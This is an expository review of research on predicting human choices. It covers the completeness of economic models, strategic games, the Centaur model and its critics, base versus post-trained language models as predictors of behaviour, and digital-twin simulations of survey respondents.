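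The result was very different when people tried to be random. Fudenberg and colleagues asked online workers to make up sequences of eight coin flips, and said they would pay only for sequences that a program could not confidently identify as human. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. If people could imitate a coin perfectly, no prediction would beat a guess of 50%. But people tend to think that heads are "due" after a run of tails, and two economic theories describe this mistake. One assumes that people behave as if they were drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with two balls marked heads and two marked tails, the chance of drawing heads again after a first head is one in three.

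Both theories beat the guess of 50%, but the better one was only 24% complete in the 2019 version of the paper. Unlike the lottery result, this figure means that the existing data contain many regularities the theories miss, so a researcher could improve the predictions considerably without learning anything more about the people who made up the sequences. The published version, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), also covers lotteries, games and random sequences.

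### Games against a stranger

In a simple game, the payoff also depends on someone else's choice, so a forecaster needs to know what each player expects the other to do. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose 1, 2 or 3 at the same time. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Her choice | Other player chooses 1 | Other player chooses 2 | Other player chooses 3 |
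|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 60 |

A player who thinks that the other will choose at random should pick 3, which pays 63 on average. Researchers call this level-1 reasoning. A level-2 player expects the other to pick 3 for this reason, and so picks 1, which then pays 70. If both pick 1, neither can earn more by changing only her own choice. This makes the pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, which is the standard prediction of game theory. Both would earn twice as much if they both picked 2, but each could then earn more by switching to 3.

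Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model in which players reason at different levels. Although the model allows several levels, it predicted the level-1 choice in every game. The model was 68% complete on one set of games and 67% complete on games like the one above, where cooperation would pay much better. Completeness rose to 97% on games where the level-1 choice was far better than the others against a random opponent. The model's score therefore depends heavily on which games the experimenter picks. Even in that easiest set, the best possible prediction from the payoffs was wrong about 27% of the time, because people make different choices in the same game.

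In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues studied a much wider range of games. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 Americans in 2,416 games with two choices per player, counting each game once for each player's position. Each participant played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end. The researchers measured completeness against a neural network that predicted the share of people making each choice. A better predictor might exist, so their figures could overstate how close the theories come to the true limit.

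Nash equilibrium was only 22% complete. A model with level-1 reasoning, risk aversion and softmax noise reached 82%. Its largest remaining fault was assuming the same amount of noise in every game. When Zhu and colleagues let another neural network set the noise for each game from its payoffs, while keeping every player at level 2, completeness rose to 96%. Letting the level of reasoning vary as well added only one more percentage point.

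Choices were noisier in games that were harder to work out, such as those that needed more steps of reasoning or involved awkward trade-offs. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In more complex games, people took longer and were less sure that they had chosen well. These correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24) but consistent with the noisier choices. The results fit resource rationality, though the researchers estimated the noise from choices and did not derive it from the effort that thinking takes. They also show a problem with using softmax with a single β. People choose less consistently when a game is hard, even if a lot is at stake, so an observer who assumes the same β everywhere would conclude that they hardly care which option they get.

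### The average person and the particular one

Most of these scores measure how well a model predicts averages. *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* reports that in such competitions, the share of variance that models explain has risen from about 70% to more than 90%, and calls this surprising because people's choices are so variable. Averaging removes much of that variability. The matrix-game study also compared games rather than people, and each CPC18 test result was an average over the choices of about 120 participants.

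CPC18 had a separate contest for predicting individuals. The organisers picked 30 participants and hid their choices in five problems each. Teams could see each person's 625 choices in 25 other problems, and the choices of at least 90 other people in the hidden problems. The naive baseline predicted that each person would behave like the average participant in the same problem. None of the 12 entries beat it, and the winning entry was nearly identical to it. Its predictions of how often a person would choose an option in a block of five rounds were typically off by about 31 percentage points, four times the error of the best predictions of averages.

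The teams could predict a person's choice from what other people did in the same problem, and hundreds of the person's own choices in other problems did not help them improve on that. In the bat-and-ball studies, by contrast, a person's earlier answers were the best guide, but those people were answering versions of one problem. The contest shows that individual differences are hard to extract from a record of choices between lotteries, though it covered only 30 people and a dozen attempts, so it does not prove that those differences are unpredictable.

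The difference between good and mediocre theories also shrinks when the target is one person. By definition, a model whose equivalent number of observations is n has an expected squared error of V + V/n on the next person, where V is the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average. The CPC18 winner was therefore only about 4% above that minimum, and the entry without theory about 7%. That difference would matter to someone forecasting the behaviour of a large group, but would be hardly noticeable when predicting one person.

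Other researchers have fitted models to each person separately. In a test of 58 theories on individuals' choices, He, Analytis and Bhatia found a version of prospect theory best. Their comparison left out BEAST because BEAST requires simulations, and it had errors in four of its 19 datasets. Agassi and Plonsky reanalysed the other 15 and added BEAST and AdaBEAST, a more flexible version that drops the separate expected-value term and lets the use of each tool vary.

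When the models were given some of a person's choices, prospect theory remained the best. AdaBEAST came fifth among the behavioural models on problems that mixed gains and losses and tenth on problems with gains only, where the original BEAST did poorly. When the models were given none of a person's choices, both versions of BEAST were among the top three on mixed problems, with no significant difference from prospect theory. The choice of problems mattered here too. AdaBEAST beat all 58 theories on the only two datasets that consisted entirely of randomly selected problems. Experimenters had designed many of the other datasets to produce particular effects.

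He, Analytis and Bhatia concluded that accurate prediction depends on curved utilities and distorted probabilities, because all the best models in their comparison had both. AdaBEAST has neither, yet its accuracy was close to the best. So even a model that predicts a person's choices well may be wrong about why she makes them. Suppose she takes the 9 shekels. If expected utility theory is right, each extra shekel matters less to her than the last, and she has chosen what is best for her. If AdaBEAST is right, she may care about every shekel equally but have imagined three rounds in which the 100 never came up. An adviser who believes the utility explanation should leave her choice alone, while one who believes the sampling explanation might show her what both options pay over a hundred rounds.

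## Language models as predictors of human choices

Prospect theory and BEAST cover only choices between gambles, and the models of strategic reasoning cover only games. A language model, a program that learns to predict how a text continues, can in principle predict behaviour in any task that can be put into words. Researchers have now tried this on hundreds of psychology experiments. Language models often predict people's next choices better than specialised theories do, but critics dispute what this shows about people. The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant seems to make many of these predictions worse.

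### Ten million choices written out as text

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments and rewrote each participant's session as text. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. A typical transcript begins with the instructions, for example to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and then lists each choice and its result in order.

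They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, to predict the choices. They left those numbers unchanged and instead trained small added components, called adapters, amounting to 0.15% of the model's size. Only errors on the participants' choices counted in training, so the adapters were not trained to reproduce the instructions.

Centaur predicts a choice from the instructions and everything that has happened in the session so far, giving each possible answer a probability. The researchers scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln P over all choices, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave each of two options a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave the actual choice a probability of 80% would score 0.22.

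| Test | Centaur | Llama without the adapters | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first row covers the 10% of participants whose data the researchers held back from training. Centaur's score there corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised model in all but one experiment. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and test it on the rest, but here it had to predict people whose choices it had not been fitted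 to.

The other rows test how far Centaur generalises. Psych-101 includes the two-step task with a story about spaceships, and the new version was about magic carpets. It also includes games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with three. The specialised model for the three-machine game did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10. Psych-101 has no logic problems, so the last row is the furthest from the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there too, though there was no specialised model to compare it with.

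### Whether Centaur uses the task

People in experiments often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, so a model could predict many choices from earlier ones without information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even when they gave it no information about the task, and that in other tasks it did worse than those models once they removed the earlier choices.

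Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best, including one where people decide whether to plant trees that differ in how leafy and branchy they are. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

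Two of these tests are weaker than they look. Without the instructions, the text still described each tree and gave the points that each choice earned, which reveals most of the task. The text after the misleading order recorded a real person pressing both keys, which was evidence that this person was ignoring the order, and a good predictor should have used it. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers when told to choose option A. That misdescribes the experiment, in which the aim was to match the participant's choice, even when that choice was wrong.

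The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, but it is evidence against the specialised models as much as against Centaur. If a model given only a list of key presses can predict people's choices better than a theory of the task can, those choices must contain regularities that the theory leaves out.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the same question in more detail by training fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 and then removing different kinds of information from the text. In one condition, they kept the choices and the sentence pattern but used generic wording in place of details about what people saw and won. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Some of that loss may have come from the strangeness of the altered text, and none of these models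 was Centaur. Still, earlier choices alone cannot explain how well the models do. Liu and Ding likewise found that Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version.

### Predicting one choice or generating a whole session

A model that predicts each next choice well may still behave unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The left one pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and these odds swap after round 50. She plays left for 55 rounds, notices the change, and plays right from then on. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices correctly, but a program that plays by this rule will never switch machines. The rule resembles "same place as now", which predicted phone locations well.

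Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this game, feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. On average it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the adapters predicted individual choices less well but switched more like the learner in the comparison data. On a card-sorting test outside Psych-101, where the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

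The two teams disagree about a task in which people have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People explore more when they have more choices left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did, 54.1 points against 52.8, and favoured the less familiar machine about as strongly. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's share of good choices did not change with the number of choices left in the way people's does. Both findings can be true, because Centaur and people can have similar averages but different patterns from round to round.

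Researchers who want to replace participants with Centaur therefore need to check whether it reproduces the pattern they are studying. Even an imperfect simulator can be useful for generating ideas. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on simulated participants, with Centaur supplying 25 for each experiment. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with people, and report that such theories can generalise to humans.

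### Whether prediction amounts to a theory

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object more broadly that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it. They argue that Centaur has none of the basic limits of the human mind and so behaves implausibly when an experimenter changes a task in simple ways. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's in the team's tests. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a similar problem with the two-step task, where Centaur reproduces people's mix of model-free and model-based choices but has no explicit mechanism for the model-based ones.

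*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. A test that Binz and colleagues had already reported does not rule this out. In economic games, Centaur correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time and an artificial agent's moves only 35% of the time. This shows only that training on human choices made Centaur better at predicting humans. A copy trained on the agent's choices might have predicted the agent just as well.

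Binz has since conceded part of the criticism. In a grant proposal, *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale* (Binz, 2026), he cites Bowers and colleagues and describes Centaur as a black box that is "not explanatory in itself". He also acknowledges that a good predictive fit does not guarantee human-like behaviour. He intends to build human-like memory, learning and planning into later models. Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no reply by publication.

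The original paper shows that Centaur can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after four experts of differing reliability had rated each one good or bad. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises complexity, while Centaur scored 72.5.

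The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the misfit fell to 71.7. The new model predicts as well as Centaur, and a person can understand how it works.

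In this example, Centaur served as an estimate of the prediction ceiling. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models this way and do not regard them as theories of cognition. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight of their models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, although the largest model was more than twenty times the size of the smallest. Their own version of Centaur scored 0.524. We would expect scores this close if the remaining error were mostly noise, though the models might also be missing patterns that a better training method would capture. On experiments outside Psych-101, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had no training on human choices. The estimated ceiling is therefore trustworthy only for kinds of experiment that the models have already seen.

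Centaur predicts choices in many experiments, although no one has been able to read a reward function from it. In terms of the agent model, it approximates a policy.

### The same person in a different task

Psych-101 does not link a person's choices across experiments, so Centaur could not learn how individuals' tendencies carry over from one task to another. For *Cross-Centaur* (2026), Asano, Suganuma and colleagues collected 261,551 decisions from 591 Americans who each did several of twelve tasks. The tasks included slot machines, gambles, estimation and sharing money. They then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

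A person's record improved the predictions slightly. When the model predicted choices between slot machines from a person's behaviour in a different kind of task, it scored 0.787, against 0.828 for Centaur (lower is better). This means that the typical probability assigned to the actual choice rose from about 44% to 46%. For sharing and cooperation, it rose from 30% to 31%. Some of the gain comes from training on these particular tasks, but Asano and colleagues found that it also depended on giving the model the right person's record. Individual tendencies therefore carry over between tasks, which the competition on lottery choices had failed to show, but they help little in predicting the next choice.

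### Base models against post-trained models

Developers usually make an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason or give answers that people approve of, which produces a post-trained model. Most researchers who simulate people use post-trained models because these are easier to obtain and question.

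*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, on predicting 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who knew a product's quality sent a message to a buyer, who then decided whether to buy. The seller profited from every sale, so over 20 rounds the buyer had to work out whether to trust the messages. In the negotiation game, the players negotiated a price, and the matrix games included ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The people were playing against language models, though none knew this for certain.

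For each decision, the researchers took the probability that a model assigned to "accept" or its equivalent. The model in each pair whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions counted as the better predictor. The researchers left out pairs in which either model rarely produced a valid answer or both predicted poorly.

| Task | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
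| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In multi-round games, base models beat post-trained models at predicting human choices by 213 comparisons to 22, or nearly ten to one. When both models received the text in the same format, base models still won by about five to one, whichever format it was. Asking the models to predict what a human would do did not help the post-trained ones, which lost 105 of 108 comparisons with that wording.

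Post-trained models predicted human choices better when there was no history between the players, as in lotteries, the one-shot games that Zhu and colleagues had collected, and the first round of longer games. In bargaining, for example, their predictions won the first-round comparison by 61 to 32 but lost the later-round comparison by 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues explain this with the difference between normative and descriptive prediction. A normative theory says how people should act, and a descriptive one says how they do act. Post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of fair, cooperative and sensible ones. In an idealised form of this training, the new probability of each answer is:

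P(post-trained) ∝ P(base) × exp(r ÷ k)

Here r is the reward for the answer, and k sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Suppose that after two insulting offers, a base model gives a 60% chance that a player accepts a third and a 40% chance that she rejects it out of anger. If acceptance earns one more point of reward than rejection and k is 0.5, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. The post-trained model then gives a 92% chance of acceptance and an 8% chance of rejection. The raters were judging how an assistant should behave, but researchers use the same probabilities to forecast how other people will behave.

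The results fit this account but don't establish all of it. The number of wins measures how consistent the advantage is, not how large. Among the largest models, the typical difference in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the matrix games. Correlation also can't show which way the predictions were wrong, because overestimating everyone's willingness to accept by the same amount would leave it unchanged.

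The most direct evidence of a normative shift comes from the one-shot games, where correlations with the Nash equilibrium were 0.28 for base models' predictions, 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.62 for people's choices. But Zhu and colleagues had found that the equilibrium is only a rough guide to what people do in these games. Post-trained models may also have predicted people's choices better than base models because they are better at working out an unfamiliar problem from its description.

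### A small gap across many experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison across a much wider range of behaviour. Their new dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They again used negative log-likelihood, and expressed the gap between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

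Post-trained models predicted people less well in almost every comparison, across three model families and all sizes. The average gap was an effect size of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect, but Centaur's much-discussed advantage over Llama on held-out participants was only 0.20.

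The gap has grown in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so a loss of information about human behaviour does not explain the growing gap.

Post-training changes which answers models favour, not just how random they are. Greater certainty alone can worsen a model's score without lowering its accuracy, which is how often its favourite option matches the person's choice. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose option A. A base model that gives A a probability of 60% scores 0.67, while a post-trained model that gives it 95% scores 1.23, which is much worse. Both models favour A, so both are right 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy as well, and found that it fell after post-training. If post-training had only made the models more certain, their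 accuracy would have stayed the same or risen.

On Psych-201, base models predicted behaviour better than post-trained models in every area of psychology tested, including choices between gambles and economic games, where Shapira and colleagues found the opposite. The most likely reason is that each text in Psych-201 covers a whole session, so the models could use the person's earlier choices. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery and one-shot game alone and asked what share of people would choose each option. Base models seem to be better at using a record of what someone has done, while post-trained models can do better with only a description of the problem. The studies also used different measures, and negative log-likelihood penalizes overconfidence more heavily than a correlation does.

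### Expecting people to behave better than they do

Training a model to behave as people want can thus make it expect people to behave better, or more rationally, than they do. The evidence is stronger for rationality. Binz and colleagues found some of the largest gaps in reasoning tasks, where people make characteristic mistakes that developers train models to avoid. Shapira and colleagues also cite work by Ryan Liu and others (2025), which found that language models assume people are more rational than they are. One plausible reading of the bargaining results is that models expect people to be kinder or more patient than they are, but neither team measured this directly.

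When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results to the text given to the model, the predictions of individual choices hardly changed (d between −0.02 and 0.02). Training on human choices worked better, and Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted people on new tasks better than its base model did (average d = 0.28). So further training makes a model less human-like only when it rewards something other than resemblance to people.

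A forecaster can often use a base model instead, but the developers of many commercial models do not release one. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot how a negotiation will go should be most cautious about its forecasts for the later rounds. The chatbot may sensibly forecast how a landlord will respond to a first request for lower rent, but then underestimate the chance that he will refuse a reasonable third offer because the second one annoyed him.

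## Simulating particular people from what they say about themselves

A chatbot usually forecasts a landlord's reply without any information about that landlord, and Binz and colleagues found that adding a few personal details hardly helped. Other researchers have given language models much more information about a person, such as a long interview or hundreds of survey answers, and told the model to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers and companies often call such a simulation a digital twin. Many of the questions are about what people believe and care about, so these studies come closer to predicting values than studies of slot machines and gambles do.

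### Two hours of interview per person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. They revised the paper in November 2026 with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which produced most of the results below. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on subjects such as race, health and politics, and following up on their replies. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

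The researchers put each person's interview transcript into the model's instructions and told the model to imitate that person. Other versions used demographic facts, a short self-description, the person's answers to other survey questions, or the interview and survey answers together. The model never received the answer it had to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

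| Source of the prediction | Correct GSS answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Demographics added almost nothing to the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer, while the two-hour interview added ten percentage points. Most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, with simulations still getting 67.1% of answers right. The researchers estimate that the interview contains the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at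 work. Interviews helped most with questions about background, work and religion, while survey answers helped most with questions about attitudes.

In games such as dividing money with a stranger or deciding how much to pay into a common pot, however, the simulations were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations given demographics, 0.29 for those given interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 for the average choice. Participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 between the two sessions, so there were stable differences between people to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A model they trained on other participants' choices had an error of 0.24, but it did this by giving nearly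 everyone the same answer.

### What "85% as accurate" meant

The 2024 version of the study became known for finding that simulations reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did after two weeks. This figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' agreement with their own earlier answers. With the older model, GPT-4o, and the revised set of questions, simulations based on interviews were right 65.6% of the time, and the ratio is 0.83. With the newer model, the ratio is 0.88, or 0.92 if the simulations also use survey answers.

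This ratio ignores the naive baseline. Giving everyone the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and 59.3 divided by 79.5 is 0.75, so a forecaster with no information about any participant would be "75% as accurate" as the participants. Completeness measures the improvement over that baseline as a share of the gap between the baseline and the two-week agreement. For the GPT-4o interview simulations, it is (65.6 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or about 31%. The newer model reaches 50% with interviews and 67% with interviews and survey answers, while demographics alone reach 5%.

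How often people repeat their own answers after two weeks is only a rough ceiling on how accurately a model can predict them. Suppose a woman says "yes" to a question 80% of the time, whenever she is asked. The probability that she gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, yet a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Her first answer is a noisy guide to her next one, so a good model could predict the next one better than her first answer does. Memory may have the opposite effect and inflate agreement, because people who remember their earlier answers will repeat them more often than their opinions alone would lead them to. Over several years, opinions can also change.

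Other researchers cannot fully check the interview simulations because the transcripts are private. Three of the researchers who built the simulations later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though they had collected the data and done the first analyses before then.

### Nineteen new studies

Toubia and colleagues made more open tests possible in 2025 by publishing Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions each. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) explains that researchers hold back 88 of the questions, from 17 tasks, to test simulations that use the rest. The original simulations were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

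In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes registered in advance. The topics ranged from hiring by algorithm to sharing misinformation. For each outcome, they compared each person's answer with the answer from a simulation given that person's earlier answers to over 500 questions. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between the two answers, as a share of the answer scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had simulations that gave higher answers.

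| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no personal information, and by an insignificant 0.002 over giving it demographics. The answers helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation of 0.20 was still weak. Changing the language model made little difference, and Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1.

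Peng and colleagues describe five distortions behind these results, including insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias and ideological bias. Insufficient individuation means the simulations stay too close to the answer the model would give for anybody. Simulated answers varied less than real ones in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Stereotyping means the simulations rely too heavily on demographics. Simulations based on the full set of answers differed from those based on demographics by 13% of the scale on average, but from the real people by 25%. Representation bias means accuracy varies between groups. It was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Ideological bias pushes answers in particular directions. For example, simulated people trusted others more than the real participants did and were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm.

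The remaining distortion, hyper-rationality, makes simulated people better informed and more logical than real ones. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, give examples from the held-back tasks in Twin-2K-500. When people are asked how many African countries there are and shown a misleading figure, their estimates move towards it. Three of the models gave the correct number, 54, in more than 90% of cases. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, five models refused it at rates between 0.2% and 9.4%. Post-training may contribute, since it rewards correct answers.

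A simulation that reproduces a bias in a famous experiment may not predict the same bias in a new situation. Peng and colleagues found that simulations showed a strong preference for the default option in a classic test of default bias, but not in a new test. This is probably because the model's training text described the classic result.

Park and colleagues looked for the same kinds of distortion in their revised study. Using interviews and survey answers together, instead of demographics, removed roughly half of the excess on seven of eight measures but did not reduce hyper-rationality in the games. It also made the simulations more individual. Simulations based on demographics matched the model's generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, those figures were 64% and 73%. It is not obvious why detailed information helped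 so much in this study and so little in the other.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) divides a person's answer to a question into the item mean, which is the average human answer, and her deviation from it. Part of the deviation is stable, meaning that it recurs when she answers the same question again, and the rest is noise. The stable part consists of a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people and a deviation specific to the question.

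Suppose the commuter on the 7:42 rates her agreement with three statements from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Item mean | General tendency | Specific to the question | Noise | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would pay extra for a quiet carriage | 20 | +3 | +15 | −4 | 34 |
| I trust the railway company | 50 | +3 | −10 | +6 | 49 |
| Trains should run more often | 85 | +3 | −5 | −2 | 81 |

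If she rates the statements again next month, only the noise will change. Nobody can separate these parts in a single answer, but researchers can estimate their typical sizes when many people answer the same questions twice, as the participants in Twin-2K-500 did about four weeks apart.

Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. General tendencies accounted for only 6.4 percentage points of the stable share, and question-specific deviations for the other 54.8. The best possible prediction could therefore explain 61.2% of the variance, but the simulations explained 5.3%. The simulations recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, even though those answers also contained noise.

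Effects that are specific to a question can still reflect broad values. A conservative outlook, for example, would raise someone's answers to some political questions and lower her answers to others, and this would count as question-specific because it does not push all her answers in one direction. People's general tendency to give high or low answers is small, so knowing it helps little in predicting any particular answer, but its small size is not evidence that people lack broad values.

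### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

A forecaster who knows only the item means would predict 20, 50 and 85 for the commuter. These predictions miss her answers by 14, 1 and 4 points, so their average accuracy is about 94%. They also correlate at 0.99 with her answers across the three statements, because she agrees most with the statement that people in general agree with most. But the forecaster would make the same predictions for every other passenger, and couldn't tell who would pay extra for a quiet carriage. A correlation across people, calculated separately for each statement, reveals this failure because the item mean is the same for everyone and can't contribute to the correlation.

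In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the item mean for everyone was more accurate than the simulations, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Predictions can therefore be close to people's answers without telling people apart. This explains how Toubia and colleagues, who measured closeness, could report good results for much the same simulations that did poorly in the 19 new studies, where the correlation of 0.20 measured how well the simulations told people apart. In a reconstruction of Toubia and colleagues' accuracy test, the simulations reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, but the item mean reached 92.6%.

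Correlation can also improve without any gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might predict 3 for both, and one with more information might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, but 3 and 5 put the two people in the right order.

High correlations can be misleading for personality scores. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographics achieved a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five traits. But the researchers calculated the correlation across the traits within each person, so a simulation could do well by predicting that most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. The average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as for giving everyone the average score. Using interviews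 and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which predicted personality from people's own writing, likewise found that simulations with low average errors often stayed close to generic expectations.

The item mean has an unfair advantage, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question. For a question that nobody has answered yet, a language model's estimate of the average may be the best available. Across the questions in the 19 new studies, the simulations' average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.77.

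### Relevant information and more information

Simulations can do better than the item mean when the person has already said something relevant. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for policies, the simulations recovered question-specific signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. People's answers were about equally stable in both sets of questions.

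This is probably much of why the interviews worked. Both the interviews and the GSS cover politics, religion, work and family. Many of the earlier answers in Twin-2K-500 came from personality and reasoning tests, which may reveal little about someone's opinion of hiring by algorithm. The choice of language model matters too, but even GPT-4o, when given the interviews, did six points better than guessing the most common answer.

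Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also report more favourable results. They simulated how 500 participants in a long-running German household survey would answer 183 held-out questions. Across 60 combinations of model, information and method, the highest accuracy was 78.8% and the highest correlation was 0.59. Ahn and colleagues point out that the model could answer many of these questions correctly without any personal information, by giving the most common answer.

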